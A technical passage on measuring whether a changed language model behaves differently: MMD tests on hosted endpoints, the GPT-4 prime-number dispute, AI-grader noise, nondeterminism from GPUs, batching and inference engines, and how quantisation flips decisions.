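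MMD = average k(y, y′) within the baseline + average k(y, y′) within the candidate − 2 × average k(y, y′) between them

Here y and y′ are two outputs for the same prompt, and k, the *kernel*, is a rule that scores their similarity. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where two outputs have the same token. It is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where they differ. Suppose the baseline writes "take with food" and "take with water", and the candidate writes "take after food" and "take after meals". If each word is a token, the baseline's two outputs match in two positions, and so do the candidate's. The four pairs of one baseline output and one candidate output match in 1.25 positions on average. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.25) = 1.5, before any scaling.

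To find out whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce, Gao and colleagues run 1,000 A/A comparisons, each time drawing two samples from the baseline and calculating the MMD between them. An evaluator who can't collect that many samples can instead shuffle the labels "baseline" and "candidate" among the outputs and recalculate the MMD, though this test may have less power.

The test was tried on five models, each asked to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in several languages. The altered versions had lower precision or carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten outputs per prompt, the median power (the chance of detecting an altered version) was 77.4%, but results varied widely. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the test detected the 4-bit version every time but the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above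 the false-alarm rate of 5%. It was also weak at telling fp16 from fp32, which store each number in 16 and 32 bits.

Because the kernel compares each position separately, it can't detect a change in which words appear together if the word frequencies at each position stay the same. Suppose the baseline answers a question about whether a drug is safe with "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, dangerous" the other half, while the candidate answers "Yes, dangerous" half the time and "No, safe" the other half. Every candidate answer contradicts itself, but the true MMD is zero because each word appears in each position as often as it does in the baseline's answers.

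Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, which are hosted copies of models that customers query over the internet. The endpoints came from nine providers serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024. A provider could reasonably use either fp32 or fp16, so the test flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed significantly from the model's outputs in both formats. Requiring both differences can't raise the false-alarm rate, because a provider that uses one of the formats will rarely fail the comparison with that format, but it makes the test less likely to catch a real change.

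The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But passing the test didn't prove that a provider ran the model at full precision. Together AI passed every test, although it told customers that it used quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

### When a test is too sensitive

A very sensitive test, like a narrow reference, flags differences that nobody cares about. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 code examples with a very small learning rate, which limits how far each update moves the weights. After one pass through the data (42 updates), their test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia extracts unrelated to code. A user who asked for an encyclopedia paragraph might not notice any difference.

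The size of the MMD is only a moderate guide to how much a difference matters. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between pairs of endpoints (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large MMD and almost the same accuracy because both endpoints failed nearly every problem, one with incorrect code and the other with nonsense.

An evaluator can reduce irrelevant alarms by choosing a kernel that ignores differences that don't matter. If the kernel compares only whether each answer is correct, the MMD for a prompt becomes the squared difference between the two versions' shares of correct answers. The sequential test that Richter and colleagues ran on toxicity scores is similarly narrow. But a narrow measure misses changes it wasn't designed to detect. The medicines company could use the correctness of doses and warnings to decide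 whether to release its fine-tune, and use flips or MMD to choose which answers its pharmacists should read.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A measure can also detect a real change and lead people to misinterpret it. In the first release of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*), and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

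Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all composite. They concluded that the model's usual guess had changed, but that both versions were equally poor at testing for primes.

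Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, so the March version was doing more than guessing "prime". The two groups probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in a range, including many that are even or end in 5, which the March version could often recognise.

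Even the balanced test doesn't show that the model lost an ability. The prompt told both versions to think step by step, but the June version no longer did, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the original gap disappeared. Finding out whether the June version could still do the task would have required a prompt that made it write out its reasoning.

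The paper's programming test had a similar problem. The June version put extra text around its code, so its replies wouldn't run as they stood. The first release of the paper counted these replies as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct. But as Narayanan and Kapoor note, changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost ability, because software built on the old format may stop working. An evaluator who needs to measure both ability and behaviour should test the new version twice, once with the prompts users already send and once with prompts adapted to it.

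### Noise from an AI grader

A language model that grades free-text answers adds noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two fixed answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's own majority verdict. At temperature zero, 2.8% of one grader's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's did. The noise was concentrated in close cases. The disagreement rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the tasks and zero on about a third.

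These figures probably overstate the noise in an ordinary test, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. He also shuffled the order of the two answers, so some changed verdicts may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Still, if verdicts on 1,000 questions varied independently at this rate, grading alone could add a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 percentage points to the score, which is nearly the size of the medicines company's apparent gain.

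Switching graders can change scores more than rerunning the same grader. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three graders as between repeat runs of one. One grader's average score for how faithful answers were to their sources was 0.898, and another's was 0.823. An evaluator who used the first grader for the baseline and the second for the candidate would report a fall of 0.075 even if the model had not changed.

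*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score it analysed. In the paper's safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. The problem is less severe in a comparison of two versions, because the grader's strictness cancels out if it is the same for both, as it is in an A/A comparison.

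A grader's bias doesn't cancel if it favours one version. Graders may favour longer answers, for instance, and fine-tuning may make a model write longer ones. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose estimating this along with the difference between models. In simplified form,

score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × version + β₃ × grader × version

where "grader" records whether a person or a model gave the score. β₁ captures general strictness, and β₃ captures any extra favour the AI grader shows to one version. The evaluator needs people to grade some outputs from both versions, because no number of AI gradings can reveal a bias that they all share. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method on simulated data, so they show how it works but not how large such favouritism usually is.

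Extra money is sometimes better spent on rerunning the models than on better grading. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of answers from each model and graded each set three times, using the majority verdict of three graders each time. Generating new answers contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the same ones. An evaluator can check which source of variance is larger by regrading the baseline's saved outputs before generating new ones.

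## Variation from hardware, batching and inference engines

The same weights can produce different text on a different type of chip, a busier server or another inference engine, even under greedy decoding. Some of this variation comes from rounding, which an evaluator can measure or suppress. But the largest gaps researchers have found between engines come mostly from unintended differences in settings. Rerunning the test won't reveal these differences, so an evaluator has to check for them directly.

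### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Most large models run in 16-bit number formats, which round heavily. In BF16, a common one, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. If the chip adds the two small numbers before adding 1, the total is closer to 1.0078 than to 1 and rounds up. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again after rounding. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

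The number of requests that a server handles together can change the order in which numbers are added. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. When a request is alone, two of the chip's processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The type of chip can also change the order, because software libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs, the chips that run most large models.

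Thinking Machines points out that a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns exactly the same numbers every time. The popular explanation that outputs vary because processors finish their work in an unpredictable order is therefore mostly wrong. A server would also return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other people send. Finishing order does sometimes matter. For example, *The Silent Hyperparameter* found that when tokens tie exactly, the engine LMDeploy's choice between them depends on which processor finishes first.

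Rounding can change a model's output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of a model at the point where its answers to one question split. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

Near ties are rare, but long answers contain many tokens. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two tokens as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The median gap was at least 4 nats, which makes the top token more than 50 times as likely as the runner-up. At about 1% of positions, though, the gap was under 0.1 nats, so the top token was at most about 10% likelier. Moving the model to another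 type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats, enough to reverse many of those near ties. If p is the chance of a flip at any one token, the chance that two answers of L tokens differ somewhere is

P(different text) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

From Cooper and colleagues' figures, p is very roughly 0.3%. A 300-token answer would then have about a 60% chance of changing, and a 2,000-token answer would almost certainly change. Their more careful version of this estimate was typically about 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

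Cooper and colleagues tested models on three GPU types. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. When they stayed on one GPU and only the make-up of the batches varied, at most 25% of repeat pairs differed. Short answers are less likely to differ, but they still can. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size under BF16 changed the first token in 2.1% of cases, and a quarter of the paired runs had diverged by the twentieth token, while no pair diverged under FP32.

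### How far the scores move

Different outputs often get the same score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

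| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9% figure comes from a test with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On that test, a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. On MATH500, the model behind the 9% figure produced different text for 99.6% of the problems under BF16, but its score had a standard deviation of only about one point. The two DeepSeek models vary more than the others on AIME'24. They write long chains of reasoning before answering, so rounding can change a token in many more places.

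A one-point standard deviation is still too large to ignore when the medicines company is judging a gain of 1.2 points. It is also a poor guide to how much other measures vary. On AIME'24, the first DeepSeek model's answer length had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the configurations. An evaluator comparing running costs would therefore need a far wider noise floor than one comparing scores.

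### Why engines disagree

*The Silent Hyperparameter* held the hardware constant and changed the engine. It ran five models on five engines and a reference, the Hugging Face library transformers, with greedy decoding, 16-bit weights (FP16) and one request at a time. It repeated every configuration with 12 seeds. The largest gap appeared when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its score ranged over 16.6 points:

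| Engine | Score as first run | Without the added start marker | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | | |
| vLLM | 78.32% | | |
| SGLang | 78.24% | | |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | | |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Without Ollama, the spread falls to 4.9 points (78.47 minus 73.54), nearly all of it due to LMDeploy. Both engines added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted. After the researchers removed the marker from LMDeploy's prompts, the five remaining scores were within about a quarter of a point of one another.

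Ollama had another hidden default, a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is poorly suited to arithmetic, because worked solutions have to repeat numbers. The paper reports the two Ollama corrections separately, so the table doesn't show what the model would score with both. If their effects were additive, the score would be 80.9%, above the reference, so the effects probably overlap.

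Numerical drift remains after an evaluator has corrected such defaults. The paper tested for this drift by switching off one optimisation at a time. One was prefix caching, in which an engine reuses earlier calculations when two prompts begin the same way. Switching it off moved scores by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The way LMDeploy breaks ties had as large an effect on one model's scores, but no optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

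Small drifts can still reverse a close ranking. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points in the reference library but lost to it by half a point in LMDeploy. When the researchers made LMDeploy break ties as the reference library does, the DeepSeek model's score fell by 3.5 points and the original order returned. All five models kept the reference order in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, but their scores are mostly far apart, while those of a fine-tune and its baseline are usually closer.

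The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The paper traced causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so a hidden default setting might explain much of that difference too. Either way, a safety test on one engine is weak evidence about a product that runs on another.

Repeating the test on the same engine would not have revealed these differences. Most engines scored the same with all 12 seeds, because greedy decoding doesn't use the seed and there were no other requests to change the batches. An evaluator who reran a baseline on SGLang would have measured a noise floor of zero, and would then have treated any difference from a candidate run on LMDeploy as a real change.

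### When the prompt is to blame

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the engine's effect on scores from that of the generation settings. They crossed three small models with five frameworks, six benchmarks and four sets of generation settings. For each model and benchmark, they calculated the variance in scores between frameworks, with scores running from 0 to 1. This variance averaged 0.00074 with greedy decoding and 0.00190 with each framework's default settings. Their headline share of 39% is the first average divided by the second.

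That 39% cannot be attributed to rounding alone, because the greedy runs still differed in how each framework prepared prompts, and Ollama used a separately converted copy of the weights. Masoudian and colleagues warn that the sources interact, so adding them in a different order could give a different split.

Their results for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on top of models, show how much prompts can affect scores. Their LangChain set-up called the same Hugging Face engine as their reference, with the same weights. Calling that engine through Hugging Face's own wrapper changed nothing, but adding LangChain on top moved the scores of a one-billion-parameter Llama by an average of 0.049 because of the way LangChain handled the prompts. Switching the same model to vLLM, which has its own kernels, moved its scores by only 0.001.

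The Qwen model's scores moved by 0.025 between the reference and vLLM. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels, but that explanation may be wrong. They list Qwen's default repetition penalty as 1.1 in Hugging Face and 1.0 in vLLM, and they don't include the penalty among the settings they fixed for greedy runs. The other two models had a penalty of 1.0 in both, and their scores barely moved. A mismatched penalty would explain this pattern at least as well as rounding in vLLM's kernels.

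### Making inference deterministic

Since changes in batch size alter the order of addition, one remedy is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical.

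Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines' trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds in a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. *CoRun* reports that batch-invariant kernels can cut a server's output by up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports an overhead of up to 56% for SGLang's deterministic mode. Both papers promote alternatives with less overhead, so these figures are probably from unfavourable cases.

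Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by controlling the batch. Their system processes each new prompt alone, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that fast ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. Throughput was 15–324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, which would let a company run reproducible tests without slowing down its customers' requests.

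An evaluator should check a deterministic mode before relying on it. *Vosti* (2026) tested such modes by sending the same prompts in different batch sizes and orders, split into chunks, and with reused prefixes. Many of the prompts were close to the lengths at which an engine switches methods. It found that some settings meant to keep the order of addition constant in SGLang and vLLM still left numerical differences.

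Determinism on one machine doesn't ensure the same output on another. *CoRun* guarantees identical output only for the same hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on three types of GPU. Every answer matched across the three in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and test. In the other, the answer to one problem differed because of a part of the calculation that their kernels don't cover.

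### What to pin, log and repeat

The medicines company should first compare the exact token sequences that reach the baseline and the candidate, because identical prompt text can become different tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's standard prompt format inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output for up to 37.6% of prompts, and these changes looked like a difference between GPUs.

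Every generation setting needs an explicit value, even if the default looks harmless. In Masoudian and colleagues' set-up, the default limit on the length of an answer was 16 tokens in vLLM and 20 in Hugging Face, while Ollama had no limit. The company should also fix the following for both versions, unless one of them is the change under test:

- the engine and its version, together with the installed packages that determine which kernels it uses;
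- the type and number of GPUs, and the number format;
- prefix caching, and the maximum number of requests in a batch.

The log should contain all of these values, the tokens of each prompt, and every answer with its length and mark. If the engine reports token probabilities, the company should save those of the top two candidates, which will show whether a changed answer first diverged where the two were almost equally likely. Users of a hosted model can't see most of this. *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends that they record the provider, the exact model name, the date and any system fingerprint that the service returns. Few researchers publish such records. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran open models but released no code, only 36% named the engine.

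With the settings fixed, the company can measure the variation that remains:

1. Run the baseline twice, one request at a time, on the same server. Any difference points to a setting that the company failed to fix or to a nondeterministic kernel.
2. Run it again at several levels of traffic, covering the range that the live service experiences.
3. Restart the server and repeat, since even identically configured servers can disagree.
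4. Repeat on each type of GPU that the live service uses.
5. Put the candidate through the same runs, because its near ties occur at different tokens and it may be less stable than the baseline.

If runs alternate between the baseline and the candidate, neither will be the only one tested when traffic is low. Other engines belong in these runs only if customers will receive answers from more than one engine.

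### When determinism is better than measuring noise

Determinism is most useful when a change should leave the output exactly as it was. Suppose an engineer rewrites the server's request logging. With deterministic inference, identical requests give identical output, so one changed token in 1,000 answers proves that the patch did something unintended. Ordinary batching noise could hide the same fault. Determinism also lets an engineer reproduce a harmful answer while looking for its cause.

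Deterministic inference helps much less with a fine-tune. Training changes the weights, which shifts the scores of all tokens slightly and breaks near ties in new ways, just as a different batch size does. Suppose all the variation between the medicines company's reruns came from rounding, giving the gap between two versions a standard deviation of about 1 point. Deterministic inference would make each version's score repeat exactly, but the measured gap would still be off by about a point, and by the same amount on every rerun.

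An A/A comparison on a deterministic server always gives a difference of exactly zero. Each score still depends on rounding, which varies with the arbitrary order in which the server adds numbers, so the company could mistake a rounding effect for a real change after fine-tuning if it took zero as its noise floor. Thinking Machines' deterministic server gave the same answer about Feynman 1,000 times, but that answer was no more representative of the model than the other versions of it. To find out how much the order of addition matters, the company has to vary it by running the model before and after fine-tuning at several batch sizes with ordinary kernels, or on several types of GPU.

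Computing in FP32 has a similar limitation. It makes reruns of one version agree almost perfectly, but new weights can still break near ties differently. It also takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which cuts memory use by 34% compared with full FP32. But if customers receive answers computed in BF16, a test in FP32 measures a slightly different product.

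Sampling several answers to each question makes the score depend less on any one answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend this to anyone with enough computing power, and recommend FP32 to those who can do only a single greedy run. With 16 sampled answers per AIME'24 problem, the first DeepSeek model's average score under BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 under BF16 and 0.7 under FP32, so most of the remaining spread probably came from random sampling, not from rounding.

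*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic evaluation in principle, arguing that a single fixed output per question rewards a model for reproducing particular wording and doesn't show how reliably it answers correctly. That is a good argument against scoring one greedy answer, but it doesn't rule out deterministic servers. Zhao and colleagues' system ties the random numbers to each request, so the same seed produces the same sampled answer however busy the server is. The company could sample 20 varied answers to every question about children's doses and still reproduce any of them exactly.

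## Judging quantised models against restart and engine variation

Blagojevich and Sunderland separated the effect of quantisation from those of engines, restarts, batching and kernels by measuring each on the same questions. Their study is a good example of what the method can and can't establish.

### Measuring each cause separately

The two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, are *decision models* released by Cloudflare. They assign a probability to each option on a fixed list in a single pass, without writing any text. Every version answered the same 2,400 questions, the first 200 from each of twelve public tests. The tests covered tasks such as identifying what a bank's customer wants, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding when an agent should use a tool.

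Blagojevich and Sunderland compared the 16-bit original with an 8-bit build (FP8) and a 4-bit build (NVFP4) on the engine vLLM, and with another 8-bit build (Q8_0) and 4-bit build (Q4_K_M) on llama.cpp. Each comparison used a single engine, so differences between engines couldn't be mistaken for effects of quantisation. They used a third engine, transformers, to measure how changes of engine, batch size and kernel affect the unquantised model.

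| What changed | Decisions changed out of 2,400, 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantisation (Q8_0, FP8) | 21, 51 | 25, 39 |
| 4-bit quantisation (Q4_K_M, NVFP4) | 139, 139 | 84, 136 |

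Causes other than quantisation changed 0 to 0.92% of decisions, 8-bit quantisation changed 0.88 to 2.12%, and 4-bit quantisation changed 3.50 to 5.79%. Every 4-bit build clearly changed more decisions than any cause other than quantisation. The 8-bit builds did so in 29 of 32 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Q8_0. Two exceptions matter little because they compare Q8_0, which ran on llama.cpp, with restarts of NVFP4 on vLLM. Restarting the original model on llama.cpp changed no decisions.

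Before analysing any quantisation results, Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions. Three held for the smaller model, including that 4-bit builds would have a larger effect than any other cause. They were wrong to expect that FP8 would change no more decisions than a restart of the 16-bit model, since FP8 changed 51 and the restart changed none. They were also wrong to expect that a change of engine would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantisation, as it mattered less. The same two predictions failed on the larger model. In both cases they had expected 8-bit quantisation to be more harmless than it was, so an evaluator who shared their expectations and skipped the measurements would have passed the 8-bit builds for the wrong reason.

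The effects of engine and quantisation aren't additive. The smaller model's FP8 build differed from the 16-bit model on 51 decisions when the 16-bit model ran on vLLM and on 47 when it ran on transformers, even though changing the engine alone altered 8. The two changes cancel on some questions and compound on others, so an evaluator who compared across engines couldn't correct the result by subtracting the number of decisions that the engine alone changed.

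### How far above the noise floor?

Knowing that an effect exceeds the noise floor doesn't tell an operator by how much. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore recommend reporting a ratio:

ratio = decisions changed by quantisation / decisions changed by the reference variation

The answer depends heavily on the denominator. The smaller model's FP8 build, with its 51 changed decisions, could have any of these ratios:

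| Reference variation | Decisions changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the NVFP4 build | 20 | 2.6 |
| Change of engine from transformers to vLLM | 8 | 6.4 |
| Restart of the FP8 build | 5 | 10.2 |
| Restart of the 16-bit original | 0 | undefined |

For their main ratios, Blagojevich and Sunderland divide the change from quantisation by the largest change from any other cause. On the 2,400 questions, this gives 1.1 for Q8_0, 1.8 to 2.6 for FP8, and 3.8 to 7 for the 4-bit builds. This method is cautious, but it compares FP8 with the noise of a different build. The variation from restarting the FP8 build is a closer match, because an operator who adopted FP8 would see it in service.

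But a ratio with five changed decisions in the denominator is very imprecise. The 95% interval for that restart runs from about 1 to 10 changed decisions, which would put the ratio between 5 and 51. The difference between the two rates is more precise, with FP8 changing 1.92 percentage points more decisions than its own restart did (interval 1.33 to 2.50). Evaluators should report this difference and its interval alongside any ratio.

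### A net loss of six questions

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran the quantised builds on all 31,275 questions in the twelve tests. The larger model's Q4_K_M build got six fewer questions right than the original, a fall of 0.02 percentage points, but it answered 1,000 questions differently. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

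Two equally good versions would produce a split like 436 to 430, so it gives no reason to think that the build is worse on average. Whether the 436 lost answers matter depends on what the decisions are for. If every mistake is equally serious, the 430 gains make up for them. If the model decides which bank customers to report for fraud, someone should check whether the new mistakes are concentrated among particular customers or do more harm than the old ones. There is clearer evidence that the smaller model's NVFP4 build is worse. It lost 769 right answers and gained 472, so its accuracy fell by 0.95 points.

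Quantisation probably didn't cause some of the 436 losses. The full-set comparison used the original model on transformers as its baseline, and moving the unquantised model to llama.cpp changed 156 decisions by itself.

### Why three restarts gave such different answers

When the three servers running the larger model's NVFP4 build were compared in pairs, they differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. Quantisation changed 136 decisions, which is 34 times the difference between the closest pair and about 6 times the difference between either of the other pairs.

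Some software times several versions of a kernel when it first starts and keeps the fastest, so a server might settle into one of two states. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the third server to test this explanation. If it were correct, the third server should have matched one of the other two exactly, but its scores differed from both on 12% of the questions.

A better explanation may be that the servers ran under different conditions. The first compiled its program from scratch and processed the full test files, while the other two loaded the compiled program from a cache and answered only the 2,400 questions. The smaller figure compares the two servers that ran under the same conditions, and both larger figures compare servers that ran under different ones. The experiment can't show which difference was responsible. An operator who often starts servers on new machines should assume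 the larger figure.

The noise floor varied fivefold, but the effect of quantisation was nearly constant. On the three servers, 137, 139 and 137 decisions differed from those of the original on transformers. A restart seems to change which close decisions flip but has little effect on how many do. Most of the uncertainty in the ratio therefore comes from its denominator, the noise floor, and extra restarts would reduce that uncertainty more than extra questions would.

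All these figures come from one computer and one family of models, and most of the restart figures come from a single pair of servers. As the number of bits fell, restart noise grew steadily in the smaller model (0, 5 and 20 decisions), but in the larger one it fell and then rose (4, 0 and 22). Other evaluators can use the same method, but they would need to measure their own figures.

### Noise floors in other studies

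Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured a noise floor in KL divergence instead of flips. They ran Qwen3-8B on the same 256 texts of 768 tokens each, and changed the kernels or split the work across more GPUs. Every change that altered the order of addition produced a KL of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text. Reruns with the same kernels matched exactly. With the kernels fixed, processing 8 or 256 texts at a time made almost no difference, so on this system the floor came from the choice of kernel rather than server load.

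Quantising the same model to 4 bits gave a KL of 29.7 nats on texts of 256 tokens. Per token, that is 400 to 500 times the noise floor, far more than the ratios of 4 to 7 that Blagojevich and Sunderland found for flips. Much of this gap arises because the ratios use different measures. Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, so a ratio of 450 in KL corresponds to about 21 in flips. The rest may come from the different models and the choice of denominator. Ratios in nats and in flips are comparable only after this conversion, and then only roughly. The conversion works well within one model and text. Felicio fitted one constant for each combination of model and text, and found that the square root of KL then predicted flip rates with a median error of 2.4%.

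The margin is much smaller at 8 bits. For Mistral-7B, Lu and Ni measured 0.13 nats per 256-token text with 8-bit integers and 0.47 with FP8. If Mistral's noise floor per token is similar to Qwen's, the 8-bit integer figure is about twice the floor and the FP8 figure about seven times. Lu and Ni avoided that noise by calculating in FP32. Someone measuring the effect of the 8-bit integer build across two ordinary servers could easily mistake the servers' noise for part of that effect.

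A noise floor can also be exactly zero. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers, and repeating an identical run always reproduced the same scores. They then moved the classifiers from full precision on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU. This changed 0.3% of labels in classifiers with a dedicated output layer, but an average of 5.6% in those that choose a label by calculating how likely the whole text would be under each one. In the worst classifier it changed 39%. Because the floor is zero, a ratio to it would be undefined, so the two designs have to be compared by their flip rates.

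Quantisation can also create noise that the original model didn't have. Some 8-bit methods set a new rounding scale for each batch, so one user's text affects how coarsely the chip rounds the numbers computed from everyone else's. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, changing the other texts in a batch of 256 changed about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive classifiers, but it changed none at full precision.

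### Why flips gather where the model is unsure

Answers flip most easily when the top margin is narrow, and Kasa and colleagues prove a limit on how wide it can be. Let m be this margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, and let TV be the total variation between its old and new probabilities. The first choice can lose at most TV and the second can gain at most TV, so the answer can change only if

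m ≤ 2 × TV

If a model gives "food" 60% and "water" 30%, the gap is 0.30, and any version within a total variation of 0.15 will still choose "food".

The results for the decision models fit this. On the full set of questions, the smaller model gave its first choice a probability below 70% on only 16% of questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in the NVFP4 build and all of the flips in the Q8_0 build.

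How many answers flip depends on what quantisation does to the margins. Several accounts fit into one equation:

new margin = a × old margin + b + random error

Here the margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the original model's probabilities for its first and second choices, and the answer flips when the new margin falls below zero. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of quantised agents, treats quantisation as purely random error, so a is 1 and b is 0. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a margin of 0.5 has a 31% chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 3 has a 0.1% chance.

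In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantisation also shrinks margins (a is below 1). According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary of the results, the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. Shrinkage can't reverse an answer by itself, but it allows a smaller error to do so. If a is 0.8, the chance of a flip at a margin of 3 rises from 0.1% to 0.8%.

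Quantisation may not always shrink margins. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found that it shifted the margins of a 421-million-parameter decision model by a constant (b) instead. The equation still predicted flip rates on new questions to within 1.1 points when they rounded the weights, but it was wrong by up to 9 points for other kinds of compression, such as deleting layers. In either case, answers with narrower margins are more likely to flip. With 4-bit rounding, a question that flipped had a narrower margin than one that didn't in about 91% of pairs.

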